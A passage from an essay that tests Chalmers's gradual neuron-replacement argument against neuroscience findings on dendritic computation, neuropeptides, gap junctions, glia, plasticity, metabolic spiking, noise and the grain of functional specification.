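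This dendritic response would let a single neuron compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which an integrate-and-fire unit cannot do. A cell computes XOR on two groups of excitatory synapses, X and Y, if it fires when either group is active alone but not when both are. In an integrate-and-fire unit, if X alone raises V to θ and Y alone does too, the two together would raise it to 2θ, so the unit fires. Gidon and colleagues built the measured dendritic response into a computer model of a neuron, with 25 synapses in each group. Either group alone set off a full dendritic spike, and both together produced a much smaller one. They did not record a living neuron computing XOR. Fişek and Häusser (2020), in *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, describe the model as simplified and the result as a demonstration in principle.

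*Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* (Li, Sun and Zang, 2026) later tested the idea in simulations of three human neurons with different shapes. The simulated cells computed XOR when the inputs arrived at scattered times, whether the synapses were on one branch or spread over several, but not when all the synapses in a group were active at the same instant. A chip that counted active synapses but ignored their timing would therefore get some cases wrong.

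In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) measured how complicated a neuron's full input-output rule is by training artificial neural networks to copy it. A network with a single hidden unit could copy an integrate-and-fire neuron. For a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from rat cortex, they needed seven layers with 128 channels each. This network scored 0.991 at predicting in which milliseconds the simulated cell would fire, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Most of the complexity came from the NMDA receptor, the glutamate channel that ketamine blocks. It passes much more current when the membrane around it is already partly depolarised, so the effect of one synapse depends on activity at neighbouring synapses.

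The seven-layer figure partly reflects the choice of network. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* puts the network's size at 9.2 million adjustable parameters and notes that four layers do almost as well as seven. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) designed a network whose parts resemble a neuron's, with inputs grouped into branches and internal variables that fade slowly. It predicted the same simulated cell's spikes about as well with roughly 8,000 parameters. They found that an accurate copy needs 10 to 20 of these fading variables, whereas the integrate-and-fire model has one. Human cells may need more, since Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025) report in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* that networks of a given depth copy simulated human neurons less accurately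 than simulated rat neurons.

All these networks copied simulations, which follow equations written by people, so we can't learn from them whether living neurons have properties that the equations leave out. They do show that a replacement would not need dendrites, because a chip with a separate input for each synapse could compute the whole rule in one place. Dendritic computation makes the rule longer but adds nothing to what passes between cells.

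### Signals that bypass synapses

Neurons also send signals using neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids that a neuron packs into containers called dense-core vesicles and releases mostly outside its synapses. The peptides drift through the fluid between cells and act on any cell that has a matching receptor, so a neuron can influence another that it doesn't touch.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped the synapses between them. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested how well this wiring predicts which neurons affect which. They engineered worms whose neurons could be activated by a pulse of light and glowed more brightly when calcium rose inside them, a sign of activity. In 113 worms, they activated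 one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the other neurons in the head. They covered 23,433 pairs, about two-thirds of those possible, and in 1,310 of them, activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second.

A model based on the wiring predicted these responses poorly. Randi and colleagues then repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that have trouble releasing dense-core vesicles. They found 53 pairs in which the first neuron affected the second in normal worms but not in mutants. These pairs are candidates for communication that bypasses synapses entirely. For example, a neuron called RID activated three types of neuron that, according to the wiring, should not have responded, and these responses were weaker or absent in the mutants. Signals in the 53 pairs took about as long as signals in other pairs, although biologists had thought of neuropeptides mainly as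 slow influences on how excitable a cell is.

*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) estimates how many pairs of neurons in the worm could signal to each other through peptides. It counts two neurons as connected if one produces a peptide, the other has a receptor for it, and their fibres run through the same bundle. By this count, the worm has about 34 per cent of all possible peptide connections, compared with 2.5 per cent of all possible synaptic connections. Only 5 per cent of the pairs with a peptide connection also have a chemical synapse. The two CAN neurons have many incoming and outgoing peptide connections but no chemical synapses, so a specification based on wiring would assign them almost no function.

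A third of all possible connections is far more than 53 pairs. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues inferred which neurons could signal to each other from the genes they express and from tests of peptides on receptors. Randi and colleagues recorded responses within 30 seconds and applied a strict statistical test, so they consider 53 a lower bound. The true number of connections that affect behaviour presumably lies in between. Randi and colleagues also caution that signalling by drifting peptides may work better in a tiny worm than in a large brain. Still, most if not all neurons in the mouse cortex produce several neuropeptides and several receptors for them.

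A chip surrounded by living cells would therefore need a supply of the right peptides, a way to release them and detectors for those that arrive. It would need further equipment for nitric oxide, a gas that neurons also use as a signal. If the neighbouring cells were also replaced with chips, real peptides would be unnecessary, but each chip would need more than a digital link in place of each synapse. It would also have to send messages to distant chips that had no synapse with it, and those messages would have to be delayed and weakened as drifting peptides would have been.

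### Gap junctions and electric fields

Some neurons are joined by gap junctions, clusters of channels that directly connect the inside of one cell to the inside of the next. Ions flow through them in both directions, so a voltage change in one cell causes a smaller change in the other, even if neither fires. In 1999 Mario Galarreta and Shaul Hestrin recorded from pairs of fast-spiking inhibitory neurons in slices of rat cortex. In roughly two-thirds of the pairs, injecting current into one cell also changed the other's voltage. This coupling helped the cells fire at the same time. The researchers found no such coupling between pyramidal cells.

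Gap junctions are also common between matching neurons on the left and right sides of the worm. Randi and colleagues found that these pairs were eight times as likely as random pairs to affect each other. Gap junctions may not be the whole reason, because matching neurons also have similar wiring and gene expression.

A chip that only exchanged spikes could not replace a neuron joined to its neighbour by a gap junction, even if it fired at exactly the right moments. Whenever the two cells' voltages differ, current flows through the junction from the cell with the higher voltage to the other. Removing the original cell would stop this current and change which inputs make the neighbour fire. The chip would need a terminal inside the neighbour, held at the voltage the original cell would have had. Gap junctions also let small molecules through, and the chip would have to exchange any that made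 a difference.

In 2025 Hyung-Bae Kwon's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University reported another direct connection, thin tubes that join the dendrites of different neurons in the mammalian cortex and can carry calcium signals. Nobody yet knows how much these tubes contribute to normal brain activity, but engineers who had finished a specification in 2024 would have had to reconsider it.

Neurons can also affect each other without any contact or chemical messenger. When current enters a neuron in one place and leaves in another, it creates a weak electric field in the surrounding fluid. The fields of many cells add up and together slightly change the voltage across the membranes of nearby cells. Costas Anastassiou and colleagues measured this effect in slices of rat cortex in 2011. The fields changed the voltage at the cell body by less than half a millivolt, far too little to make a resting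 neuron fire. But in neurons that were already firing, fields that fluctuated fewer than eight times a second strongly influenced when the spikes came.

Testing a single chip would not reveal whether it needs to reproduce a neuron's electric field, because one neuron contributes so little to the total field that its neighbours would hardly be affected by the loss. But if the surgeon replaced a million neurons in the same region with chips that produced no field, the remaining neurons would be in a much weaker field, and their spikes might come at different times. The chips would therefore have to produce currents that recreated the field, at least until no living cells were left to respond to it.

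### Glia, and Chalmers's provision for them

Astrocytes are glial cells whose fine branches wrap around synapses. Certain transmitters raise the calcium level inside them, and they can respond by releasing chemicals that act on neurons. In 2016 Zhiguo Ma and colleagues showed that this signalling affects behaviour in fruit-fly larvae. Some larval neurons release octopamine and tyramine, the insect counterparts of noradrenaline. These bind to a receptor on astrocytes, calcium enters through a channel called Water witch, and the astrocytes then inhibit neurons that release dopamine. When Ma and colleagues disrupted the receptor or the channel in astrocytes alone, the larvae were worse at moving towards odours and at responding to a sudden touch.

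Astrocytes can also keep track of events over time. In 2019 Yu Mu and colleagues put larval zebrafish in a virtual environment where swimming did not move them forward. Calcium built up in the fish's astrocytes with each failed attempt, and eventually the fish stopped trying. Interfering with the astrocytes made the fish less likely to give up. In 2025 Thomas Papouin's laboratory at Washington University in St Louis found that astrocytes play a similar role at synapses in mice. Noradrenaline weakens certain synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, by acting on astrocytes, which release a chemical that then acts on the neurons. The effect depends on the astrocytes' noradrenaline receptors and not on the neurons' own, although researchers had assumed that noradrenaline acts on the neurons directly.

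Chalmers allowed for this kind of discovery by stipulating that the surgeon also replaces glia if they matter. I think this is fair, since his principle doesn't require the components to be neurons. The experiments on flies and fish suggest that glia do matter, so a brain with silicon neurons and living astrocytes would be only an intermediate case in the series.

However, this provision means that the first premise of the replacement argument must also hold for astrocytes, which researchers understand less well than neurons. Astrocytes are also harder to treat as separate units, because gap junctions join them into large networks. A replacement astrocyte would have to feed the living neurons nearby and clear away their used neurotransmitter until the last of those neurons had been replaced, so its specification would depend on how far the surgery had progressed.

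Chalmers's remark covers cells, but a drifting peptide or an electric field is not a cell that anyone could replace. His definition can still account for them, because its dependency rules can link components that do not touch.

### A rule that changes with use

So far I have treated the rule for firing as fixed, but a neuron's activity changes how it responds later. When a neuron fires, the spike also travels backwards into its dendrites and lets calcium in. *Spatial characterization of backpropagating action potential-evoked Ca2+ signals* explains that the size and timing of this calcium signal relative to a synapse's input determine whether the synapse becomes stronger or weaker. Guoqiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo measured the effect of timing in cultured rat neurons in 1998. They paired an input with a spike 60 times, once a second. The synapse grew stronger if the input came up to 20 milliseconds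 before the spike and weaker if it came up to 20 milliseconds after.

Changes in synaptic strength may not be the only way neurons store past experience. Fredrik Johansson and colleagues (2014) trained single Purkinje cells, which are large neurons in the cerebellum, in ferrets. They stimulated one set of each cell's input fibres and, after a fixed delay, another set. After many repetitions, the cell responded to the first stimulus with a pause in its firing, timed to match the delay. Nothing in the input indicated when to pause, and the timing survived when the researchers used drugs to block the neighbouring inhibitory cells. They concluded that the cell itself measures the interval. A chip that adjusted only the strengths of its inputs could not learn this timing.

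Neurons also gain and lose connections. Joshua Trachtenberg and colleagues repeatedly photographed dendritic spines, the small bumps that receive most excitatory synapses, in the cortex of living adult mice. They reported in 2002 that about half of the spines lasted at least a month, and the others appeared and disappeared within days.

These findings rule out a chip that always responds to the same input in the same way, but they leave open whether a chip with a fixed specification could replace the neuron. The toy neuron in the first section that tired after a hundred cycles needed extra states to record its past, and a real neuron needs many more. The strength of each synapse can be one such state, with zero for a synapse that has not formed yet, and the learning rule can be one of the dependency rules. Earlier activity can also change how readily a synapse strengthens later, which neuroscientists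 call metaplasticity, but a designer can add states for that too. Jaeger would have to show that adding states eventually stops working.

### Spikes that may protect the neuron

Neurons often fire without apparent input, in waking and sleeping animals and even in slices of tissue in a dish. This is puzzling because every spike uses energy. In *Metabolically regulated spiking could serve neuronal energy homeostasis*, Chintaluri and Vogels (2023) suggest that some of these spikes protect the neuron from harmful by-products of its own metabolism.

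The proposal depends on how mitochondria, the structures that produce most of a neuron's usable energy, work. They pass electrons along a chain of proteins and use the energy this releases to pump protons across a membrane. The protons flow back through an enzyme that converts a molecule called ADP into ATP, which powers most of the cell's activities. Using ATP turns it back into ADP, which the enzyme can convert again. Some electrons escape from the chain and form reactive oxygen species, which damage the cell at high levels.

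More electrons escape when the cell needs a lot of ATP, because more of them are passing along the chain. More can also escape when the cell needs very little, because ADP runs short, the protons can't flow back, and the chain stalls with electrons still on it. The cell is therefore safest when it uses ATP at a moderate rate.

Chintaluri and Vogels argue that a quiet neuron is especially exposed to the second danger. Neurons keep almost no long-term energy reserves, and Chintaluri and Vogels assume that neurons keep their mitochondria ready to produce ATP immediately. A neuron may use up to 80 per cent of its ATP to process inputs, so most of its demand for ATP disappears when the inputs stop. Firing a spike would help, because the neuron must then use ATP to pump ions back across its membrane.

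They explored the idea in a series of computer models. In one of them, the neuron's firing depends on a metabolic signal

M = R × (A − A₀),

where R is the level of reactive oxygen species, A is the level of ATP, and A₀ is the level of ATP at which R is lowest. In a neuron that has been quiet for too long, R and A are both high, so M is large and positive. Above a certain threshold, the model neuron fires without any input. In an overworked neuron, R is high but A is low, so M is negative. Below a second threshold, the neuron stops firing even if its inputs would normally make it fire. Depending on how much ATP each spike uses, the model produces single spikes, bursts or continuous firing, all of which occur in real neurons.

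In another model, Chintaluri and Vogels connected 8,000 excitatory and 2,000 inhibitory neurons. When they switched off the network's external input, activity died away. Then the metabolic signal made a few neurons fire, these excited others, and activity spread through the network in waves. The durations of these waves followed a pattern that researchers have also seen in living tissue.

All of this is modelling, with no new measurements. Researchers have found that low demand for energy raises reactive oxygen species in other kinds of cell, but Chintaluri and Vogels acknowledge that nobody has observed this in neurons. The most relevant experiments are on neurons that put fruit flies to sleep. When a fly goes without sleep, reactive oxygen species build up in these neurons and alter a potassium channel, which makes the neurons fire faster. Chintaluri and Vogels reproduced the faster firing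 in a model of the channel. The fly experiments are good evidence that a neuron's metabolism can affect behaviour through its firing, but not that the extra spikes protect the neuron.

They also cite an experiment in which briefly suppressing a neuron's firing left it more excitable long afterwards. That fits their hypothesis, but Alexandra Nelson and colleagues, who published the experiment in 2003, traced the change to a fall in calcium inside the cell, so reactive oxygen species may not have been involved. A better test, which Chintaluri and Vogels themselves propose, would be to hold Purkinje cells silent with a steady current. If they are right, ATP and reactive oxygen species should both rise, and the cells should die sooner. They expect exceptions, such as the light-sensitive cells of the retina, which signal with graded voltages instead of spikes.

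Even if the hypothesis is true of neurons, a chip's spikes would not protect it from anything, because a chip has no mitochondria. This difference would not affect Chalmers's argument, which only requires the chip to fire when the neuron would have, because other cells receive the same spike whatever caused it.

Getting the timing right would still be difficult. The chip would have to keep a running estimate of the original neuron's metabolic state, based on the inputs it had received and the fuel available nearby. In the fly's sleep neurons, this state changes over hours, so engineers working from short recordings of well-rested flies would probably miss the changes. Their chips might keep a fly awake when it needed sleep. The chips would also have to keep simulating a danger they didn't face, even after every living cell had been replaced.

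### What a growing list shows

The integrate-and-fire model was incomplete in 1907, and longer lists of a neuron's functions were still incomplete in 2000 and even in 2024. It is reasonable to infer that today's list is incomplete too. This supports the practical form of Jaeger's objection, that we can never be sure a specification includes everything.

The list may still end. Chemists kept finding new elements in nature for centuries until they had found nearly all of them, while mathematicians will never run out of new prime numbers. Both lists grew early on, so we can't judge from the number of items found so far whether a list will end. We need a reason to expect an end or a proof that there isn't one.

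The list of known neuropeptide signals, for example, has grown quickly but has limits. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) mapped the worm's signals outside synapses but could include only some of its neuropeptides. The later map by Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues drew on a screen that tested more than 55,000 pairs of peptides and receptors and found 461 in which the peptide activated the receptor. Many receptors still have no known partner. But the worm's genome has only about 150 genes for known or likely peptide receptors and at least 159 for the proteins from which it makes peptides, so biologists can work through the remaining candidates.

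The other additions have also been limited, because none required a new kind of influence across the cell's boundary. Dendritic computation and metabolic spikes concern what happens inside the cell. Gap junctions, nanotubes, astrocytes and peptides all involve the exchange of ions or other molecules, and electric fields were already among the few kinds of influence that can cross the boundary. Research can also shorten a specification. Spieler and colleagues used thousands of parameters to reproduce a simulated neuron that had seemed to need millions.

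A defender of the in-principle objection could reply that the problem is how these influences combine, since the effect of a peptide may depend on the current state and history of the cell it reaches. Randi and colleagues found that activating the same neuron could produce different responses on different occasions, sometimes even excitation one time and inhibition another. They attributed this to changes in the network's state, plasticity and differences between worms, all of which a longer specification could include. The in-principle objection would be right if no finite set of such variables could account for the differences. But nobody has shown this, and so far adding what the wiring leaves out has helped, since simulations based on the measured signals predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than those based on its wiring.

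## How close a copy has to be

Even if biologists listed everything a neuron does, an engineer would still have to decide how closely a replacement must match each item. The replacement might send a spike that arrives a ten-thousandth of a second late, or release 4,990 molecules of neurotransmitter instead of 5,000. Whether such differences count depends on the grain of the specification, or its level of detail.

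Describing a system at a finer grain makes the description much larger. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers supposes for one calculation that a system has a billion parts with ten possible states each. The whole system then has 10 to the power of a billion possible states, and its functional organisation has to specify which state follows each one. With a hundred states per part, the figure becomes 10 to the power of two billion. Chalmers requires behaviour to match only to "some appropriate level of precision" and does not say which level is appropriate, so his behavioural standard does not settle how fine the description must be.

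### A millisecond's difference

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, argues that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate in a different material does not really make sense. Suppose a process takes a millisecond longer in the replacement than it did in the brain, or two processes that used to coincide are slightly out of step. Godfrey-Smith calls it an ill-posed question whether the replacement is still perfect, because we can say only that the two systems are similar to some degree. The same goes for a few ions more or fewer, and for behaviour, since a person who lifts an arm twice may lift it a millimetre higher the second time. He thinks philosophers overlooked this partly because they modelled the mind on machine tables, which give the order of a machine's states but not how long each one lasts.

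One could answer that a duplicate only has to include whatever affects how the brain functions, and Chalmers says something like this in a later book, *Reality+*. Godfrey-Smith replies that an extra millisecond makes a tiny difference to how the brain functions. If experience depends on the process that runs longer, it makes a tiny difference to experience too.

He concludes that, because no chip matches its neuron exactly, small differences build up as the surgeon works through the brain. They affect how the brain works and the timing and regularity of what the person does. Unlike Chalmers's Joe, such a person no longer functions perfectly, so their experience might change in step with their functioning, "First a little, then a lot." Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, gives a similar answer to the dancing qualia case. He argues that switching between a living circuit and a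 silicon backup would cause sudden changes in thought and behaviour at some level of detail, even if they were small. He regards the changes in behaviour as symptoms of many internal differences that might alter experience, and does not claim that the behavioural changes themselves would alter it.

The philosopher Ned Block rejects the replacement argument for another reason. He says that experience might have changed even if the person behaved exactly as before, and that to assume otherwise is to assume the conclusion. Godfrey-Smith more or less agrees but considers grain the more basic problem. He thinks that anyone who grants that the altered brain works in exactly the same way is already under a lot of pressure to accept the conclusion, and that nobody should grant that premise.

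He is right that the argument cannot assume perfection, but this leaves open how large the differences would be. He accepts that a computer might still reproduce everything important. Timing is also an awkward example for him, because it is what silicon does best. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while neurons work in milliseconds and their timing is not very precise. *A computational paradigm for dynamic logic-gates in neuronal activity* describes an experiment in which researchers used drugs to isolate cultured cortical neurons from their neighbours, then stimulated them ten times a second. Over a few hundred stimulations, the delay before each spike grew by a few milliseconds. A neuron's own timing can therefore drift by more than the disputed millisecond in about a minute. A good chip would have to drift in the same way, because a constant delay would soon be wrong even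 if it was accurate at the start.

### Noise, and what the brain might have done

In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers argues that for copying our cognitive capacities, "a close approximation is as good as the real thing". He considers the objection that brains vary continuously while computers round numbers off, and that in some systems a tiny rounding error grows into a large one. He replies that random fluctuations in the brain swamp any detail below a certain size, for which he suggests 10⁻¹⁰ on an appropriate scale. A simulation accurate to, say, 10⁻²⁰ would then do as well as the brain can reliably do. It might sometimes do something the brain would not have done, but the brain might have done the same thing if its noise had been slightly different.

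This gives a sensible answer to the question about the millisecond. A chip has to stay within the range of things the neuron might have done, but it doesn't have to do what the neuron would have done on each occasion.

Besides staying within the range, the chip has to produce each output about as often as the neuron would, and in similar sequences. A coin that always lands heads is a poor copy of a fair coin, even though each toss gives a result the fair coin could have given. Chalmers mentions that a simulation could approximate the noise as well, "if we want to", but a faithful copy has to include it.

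The sequence of a neuron's outputs matters because much of what looks like noise depends on the neuron's past. In *Synaptic dynamics contribute to long-term single neuron response fluctuations*, Reinartz, Biro and colleagues (2014) describe variations in a neuron's firing rate that are correlated over times from milliseconds to several hours. A chip that drew an independent random number at every step could have the right spread of outputs at each moment and still produce the wrong pattern over several hours.

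Godfrey-Smith's answer to Chalmers relies on this sensitivity to history. He says that neurons change as they operate normally, so they do not respond the same way twice to the same stimulus, and the rules they follow keep changing. Small differences between a brain and a duplicate therefore compound over time, and comparing what the two might do in a single operation does not show how much those differences matter. He also counts the role of noise as a functional feature of living systems that an ordinary computer lacks.

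Compounding alone does not defeat Chalmers's reply. Two molecule-for-molecule copies of the same living brain, in identical surroundings, would soon diverge because of random events in their cells, and they would grow further apart as each learned from what it had done. Neither would be a defective copy, because each would have a history the other might have had. A silicon brain that changed with use by the same rules, and had the same kind of noise, would be in the same position.

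A bias is more serious. Suppose a coin lands heads 50.1 per cent of the time. Over a hundred tosses, it would be hard to tell from a fair coin. Over a million tosses, it would land heads about 501,000 times, while a fair coin's count would typically differ from 500,000 by only about 500. A chip with a slight bias that the neuron lacks could likewise seem identical to the neuron at first but gradually change the course of a person's life. Whether this happens depends on the size of the bias, how many chips have it and how long they run.

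### How small the errors would have to be

A simple calculation shows how small the errors must be to guarantee a good copy. It divides time into steps of a millisecond. The neuron and the chip that replaces it each have some probability of producing each possible output in the next step, given everything that has happened so far. Let e be the largest difference between their probabilities for any outcome, across all possible histories. For the biased coin, e is 0.001.

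Now start the original brain and the silicon copy in the same state, with the same inputs.

1. Because their probabilities differ by at most e, one can pair up the random events in a neuron and its chip so that they produce different outputs in at most a fraction e of cases.
2. As long as no pair has produced different outputs, the two brains have the same history, so the same limit applies at the next step.
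3. With n units and T steps, there are n × T occasions on which a first difference could occur. The chance that one occurs is therefore at most n × T × e.

So take anything the brain might do in that time, such as making its owner say "yes". Its probability in the copy is within n × T × e of its probability in the original. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. To guarantee that no probability is off by more than 1 per cent, e must be no larger than this:

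| Time covered | Steps | Largest e |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 1,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One day | 86.4 million | 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 80 years | 2.5 trillion | 4.6 × 10⁻²⁶ |

These standards are unreasonably strict. A chip that met even the first would depart from what its neuron did only about once in 270,000 years, and no feasible series of tests could confirm that accuracy. If the replacement argument required it, the argument's second premise, that some artificial part can fill the role, would be hard to defend.

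These figures describe a worst case, and there are reasons to think a brain needs much less precision. The calculation treats one extra spike in one neuron as a complete failure, but a person who says a word a millisecond late has still said the same word. It also assumes that two histories never converge once they differ, but someone who reaches slightly to the left of a cup sees the error and corrects it. Many single neurons also correct themselves by becoming less excitable when they have been firing too much, which is a form of homeostasis. A chip with the same self-correction could cancel some of its bias before it accumulated.

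Feedback can also magnify errors. In 2010 Michael London and colleagues estimated that one extra spike in a neuron of a rat's cortex leads to about 28 extra spikes in the cells it connects to. This does not make the limit worse, because the calculation already treats the first difference as a failure, however large its effects. London and colleagues inferred that the cortex must be very noisy, and that it probably relies more on firing rates than on the exact timing of spikes. If so, the brain already works despite errors like those a slightly inaccurate chip would add.

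Noise also hides small biases, so their effects add up more slowly than the calculation assumes. For a hundred tosses of the biased coin, it allows a difference of 10 per cent in the probability of some outcome, but the largest real difference is about 0.8 per cent. Chalmers's own figures give a more striking example. Suppose that the noise in a neuron's state follows a bell curve of width s = 10⁻¹⁰, and that the chip shifts the state by at most d = 10⁻²⁰ at each step. Then e is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, and for one second the limit n × T × e comes to about 3,400. This is useless, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. A sharper limit for errors of this kind is

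½ × (d/s) × √(n × T),

which gives about 0.05 per cent for one second and 14 per cent for one day. On these figures, Chalmers's suggested precision is ample for a moment of experience, though it guarantees nothing over a lifetime. Real neurons are much noisier than one part in ten billion, and greater noise would hide larger errors.

The square root helps only if the chip's rule is right apart from small inaccuracies. Omissions are far worse, because a chip that cannot respond to ketamine, for example, may match its neuron until the patient is given the drug for an operation and then behave almost entirely differently. Mass-produced chips of a single design would also tend to err in the same direction, so errors that were negligible in each chip would not average out across the brain.

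### Similar rhythms from different parts

The calculation doesn't show how much inaccuracy a real nervous system can tolerate. Some of the best evidence on this comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that controls stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of cells fire bursts of spikes in a fixed order.

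Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit, varying the strengths of the synapses and the internal properties of the cells. They found that circuits with very different settings could produce virtually indistinguishable activity. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a later model in which, across circuits with similar rhythms, seven of the 15 parameters each covered over 94 per cent of the range the researchers allowed.

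These results come from models, and Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, in *Models wagging the dog*, questioned whether a database of simulations can establish how much real circuits vary. Measurements on animals have since given the claim better support. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that many properties important to the crustacean circuit vary two- to sixfold, and suggests that each animal has found its own way of producing movements that are "good enough".

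So a replacement for one of these neurons would not need exactly the same number of each type of channel as the original. But values within the range found in healthy crabs would not necessarily work. In a given crab, a strong current in one place may make up for a weak one elsewhere, so a neuron that works well in one animal might disrupt the rhythm in another. The replacement has to suit the particular cells around it or adjust itself to them.

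Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, measured how much change such circuits can take. They built 100 models of the pyloric circuit with similar rhythms. Each model had 34 conductances, 27 in the cells and seven in the synapses. A conductance measures how easily current flows through a type of channel or synapse. They then changed the conductances at random, first by small percentages and eventually by up to 100% in either direction, which could remove a conductance or double it. For each size of change, they tried 1,000 variants of every model and counted how many kept the rhythm.

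Fewer variants kept the circuit's behavior as the changes grew larger. All 100 models withstood changes to their synapses better than changes inside their cells. This makes replacing neurons harder, because a chip has to imitate the properties inside the cell. Another study of the circuit, *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, notes that neural systems can be robust to some changes in their parameters and highly sensitive to others. An engineer therefore needs to know which properties can vary, and in what combinations, as well as how much they vary overall.

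Circuits that match under ordinary conditions may also differ under unusual ones. Marder's laboratory exposed the circuits of different crabs to changes in temperature, acidity and potassium. All of them coped well with large changes, but extreme changes made the rhythm break down and revealed hidden differences between animals. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that a circuit has many more adjustable properties than its output has features, so many different circuits can produce the same output. The crabs' circuits are therefore equivalent for working a stomach in normal seawater, but not in everything they are disposed to do, which is what Chalmers's definition requires.

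The researchers also decided what counted as the same rhythm. They compared features such as the length and order of the bursts, which were similar but not identical across the 100 models. This level of detail is reasonable for a stomach, since food has to move through it at roughly the right time. Nobody knows which features of activity in a human brain would have to stay the same for someone to keep seeing red.

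A neuron can last a lifetime, but it replaces most of its proteins, including its ion channels, within days or weeks, and the number of each kind fluctuates. The temperature of the brain also varies by about a degree over a day, and many channels open and close roughly a tenth faster for each degree of warming. People stay conscious through these changes and notice little or no difference in their experience. Having a recognisably similar experience therefore probably does not depend on an exact count of molecules, or on the speed of every channel to within a few per cent. However, a cell replaces old potassium channels with new ones of the same kind, so turnover is good evidence that the amounts can vary, but does not show whether a different mechanism could do the same job.

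### When a description can stand alone

An engineer who cannot copy every detail needs to know when it is safe to stop adding more. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth points to measures that address this problem, including some that Fernando Rosas and colleagues published in 2024. These measures test whether a coarse description of a system is self-contained.

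A description has informational closure if someone who knows it can predict its future as well as someone who also knows all the finer details. Let Z be the coarse description of a system up to now, X the fine description up to now, and Z′ the coarse description at the next moment. Closure then means that

I(X; Z′ | Z) = 0,

where the left-hand side is the amount of information that X adds about Z′ for someone who already knows Z. Causal closure is the corresponding idea for interventions. A description has it if setting the coarse variables determines what happens to them next as fully as setting the finer details would.

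For example, a neuron might fire in response to a stimulus only if it has enough fuel, which it has half the time, regardless of its past firing. A description that includes only stimuli and spikes leaves each response as uncertain as a fair coin toss, which is one bit of uncertainty. Knowing whether the neuron has enough fuel would remove that uncertainty, so the description falls one bit short of closure. The engineer can fix this by adding a variable with two values, "enough fuel" and "too little", without listing any molecules.

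If the neuron instead fires half the time, and no finer detail would help predict when, the description in terms of spikes is already closed. Closure thus distinguishes true randomness from variation that only looks random. A chip can imitate true randomness with its own random numbers, as Chalmers proposes, but where the variation reflects the cell's history or chemistry, as Godfrey-Smith emphasises, the chip has to keep track of whatever causes it.

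If a description is causally closed, any system that follows the same probabilities at that level will behave the same way at that level, whatever it is made of. Computers have this property by design. A programmer can ignore the exact voltage in a memory cell because the hardware treats every voltage within a certain range as a 1. Seth warns against assuming that brains are similar, because there was no evolutionary pressure to keep their levels separate. He says that the new measures may help to find out how far neural activity can be separated from finer detail, which makes this an open question for experiments.

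Even a positive result would have two limits. First, a closed description can be useless for building a copy. A description that includes only whether a brain weighs more than a kilogram is almost perfectly closed, since knowing the state of each neuron would hardly improve a prediction of the brain's weight. The engineer needs a closed description that also determines what the person does. Second, a description that is closed for a resting brain at normal temperature might not be closed in a fever or under anaesthesia, as the crabs illustrate.

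### Too coarse or too fine

An older argument holds that different kinds of brain can have the same mental states, because people and octopuses both get hungry but have very different brains, so hunger cannot be a particular kind of brain state. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, the philosophers Bechtel and Mundale (1997) raised the problem of grain against this argument, objecting that it describes minds coarsely and brains finely. Human and octopus hunger also differ in fine detail, because the two animals look for different foods in different ways. Brains of different species, in turn, have a lot in common when described coarsely. The anatomist Korbinian Brodmann used 55 species in the work behind his map of the cortex, and numbered what he took to be the same areas in each. Much of the apparent mismatch disappears if we use the same grain for minds and brains. A longer version, *Multiple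 realizability revisited* (1999), adds that philosophers had paid too little attention to why people classify minds and brains.

Bechtel and Mundale wrote about living animals, but their point creates a dilemma for the replacement argument. If the specification describes a neuron coarsely, for instance by its spikes alone, many artificial parts could meet it, but it may omit something that experience depends on. If it includes every channel and metabolic reaction, it may omit nothing, but perhaps only a living neuron could meet it. The argument needs a specification detailed enough to include everything experience depends on, but coarse enough that something other than a cell could meet it.

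The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes a similar dilemma from Lawrence Shapiro. Shapiro argues that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are not two different ways of being a corkscrew, because they share all the properties that matter for pulling corks. If two devices did differ in those properties, they would be different kinds of thing, with little in common worth stating. By this reasoning, a chip with all the relevant properties of a neuron would not be a different way of being a neuron. A defender of the replacement argument can accept this, because the argument requires only that silicon make no more difference to experience than aluminium makes to pulling corks.

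Mark Couch points out that the eyes of octopuses and primates have similar functions but not the same ones. They have different pigments and retinas and focus light differently, so they respond to different stimuli and at different speeds. Chalmers's principle covers only systems with the same organisation. If the replacement chips are only similar to neurons, the argument needs a further principle, that small differences in organisation make only small differences to experience. The evidence from molecular turnover and body temperature supports this principle for the small differences that brains already undergo, but gives weaker support for differences that no living brain has ever had.

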